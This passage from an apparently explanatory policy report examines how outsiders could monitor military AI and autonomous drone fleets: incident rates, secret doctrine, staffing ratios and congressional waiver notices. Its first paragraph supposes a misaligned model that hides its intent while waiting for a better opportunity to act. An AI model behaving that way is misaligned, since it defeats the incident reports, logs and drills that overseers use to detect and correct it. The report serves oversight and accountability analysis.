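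A rising incident count would not by itself show that the systems were getting worse. If a force reported 12 incidents in 1,000 missions one year and 30 in 10,000 the next, the count would more than double while the rate fell from 1.2% to 0.3%. The rate could also fall because officers stopped reporting incidents. Even a low rate would not rule out a misaligned model that was waiting for a better opportunity to act. Incident reports would be most useful if investigators could compare them with the systems' own logs and the results of surprise drills.

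An internal Pentagon database could help officials fix faults, but the public might never learn about them unless Congress required the Pentagon to publish regular totals and describe the most serious cases.

### When the doctrine is secret

Many of these thresholds could be crossed in documents that outsiders will never read. DiNapoli points to Ashley Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* (2025), which examines how government secrecy combines with the opacity of AI. The public can't see the rule that lets a model act, and even an officer who can see it may not understand why the model acted as it did. The Brennan Center argues that the public lacks even basic information about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and how well they work.

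When militaries can keep changes secret, the absence of public signs is weaker evidence that the risk is low. Suppose that the sign with a 60% chance of appearing if the risk is present, and a 15% chance if it isn't, becomes public only half the time it appears. Seeing it would still raise a 10% estimate of the risk to 31%. Not seeing it would lower the estimate only to about 8%, compared with 5% if every such change became public.

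Restricted manuals sometimes become public. In November 2016, Aftergood (2016) described a newly disclosed 230-page Pentagon manual on selecting and checking targets, dated that May and marked for official use only. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 reached reporters in less than three months, though the public has seen only parts of it. These delays matter most when a force already has its drones and can change their permissions overnight.

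Where doctrine is missing, budgets can provide some of the evidence. The Brennan Center's $75 billion figure leaves out secret programmes and those where the use of AI is unclear, so it can't show that nothing alarming is happening. Staffing figures may reveal more. If a service goes from 1,000 drones and 500 operators to 10,000 drones and 600 operators, it goes from 2 drones per operator to about 17. Unless most of the drones are in storage, software must be doing much more of the work, whatever the manual requires.

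Course outlines and exams for the new robotics career fields can show whether the service expects people to be able to regain control of a fleet whose software has failed. The service may not expect this if students learn only to enter goals and monitor a screen. Planning courses deserve the same attention, because Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that Amoussou dates to March 2025, is bringing AI into the preparation of operations. Planners who have never written a plan without AI would find it hard to judge the plans it produces.

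Notices to Congress are the most direct substitute. When the Pentagon waives part of Directive 3000.09, it has 30 days to send the defence committees its reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected length of the waiver. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires an unclassified notice, allows a classified annex and doesn't require anyone to publish the notice. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not send an update if a waiver lasts longer than expected. A six-month exception could become standing authority without a second notice. They suggest requiring a new notice for each extension, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

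Another provision requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028, but the definition covers only those with at least 500 users a year. It could miss a program that let five officers direct an entire drone fleet, even though it would cover a chatbot for office staff. A Pentagon committee on advanced AI must also give Congress a broader report by January 31, 2027. That report must include guardrails for keeping appropriate human decision-making, so it could set out drills, time limits or an independent off-switch. As of June 30, no public document showed whether the committee had been set up.

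Outsiders have fewer sources to use in place of Russian and Chinese doctrine. For China they have purchasing requests and official newspapers, and for Russia they have wreckage such as the V2U's. They would learn very little from wreckage about a command program running in a distant data centre, so a government could give such a program lasting authority over a fleet before any of the table's public signs appeared.
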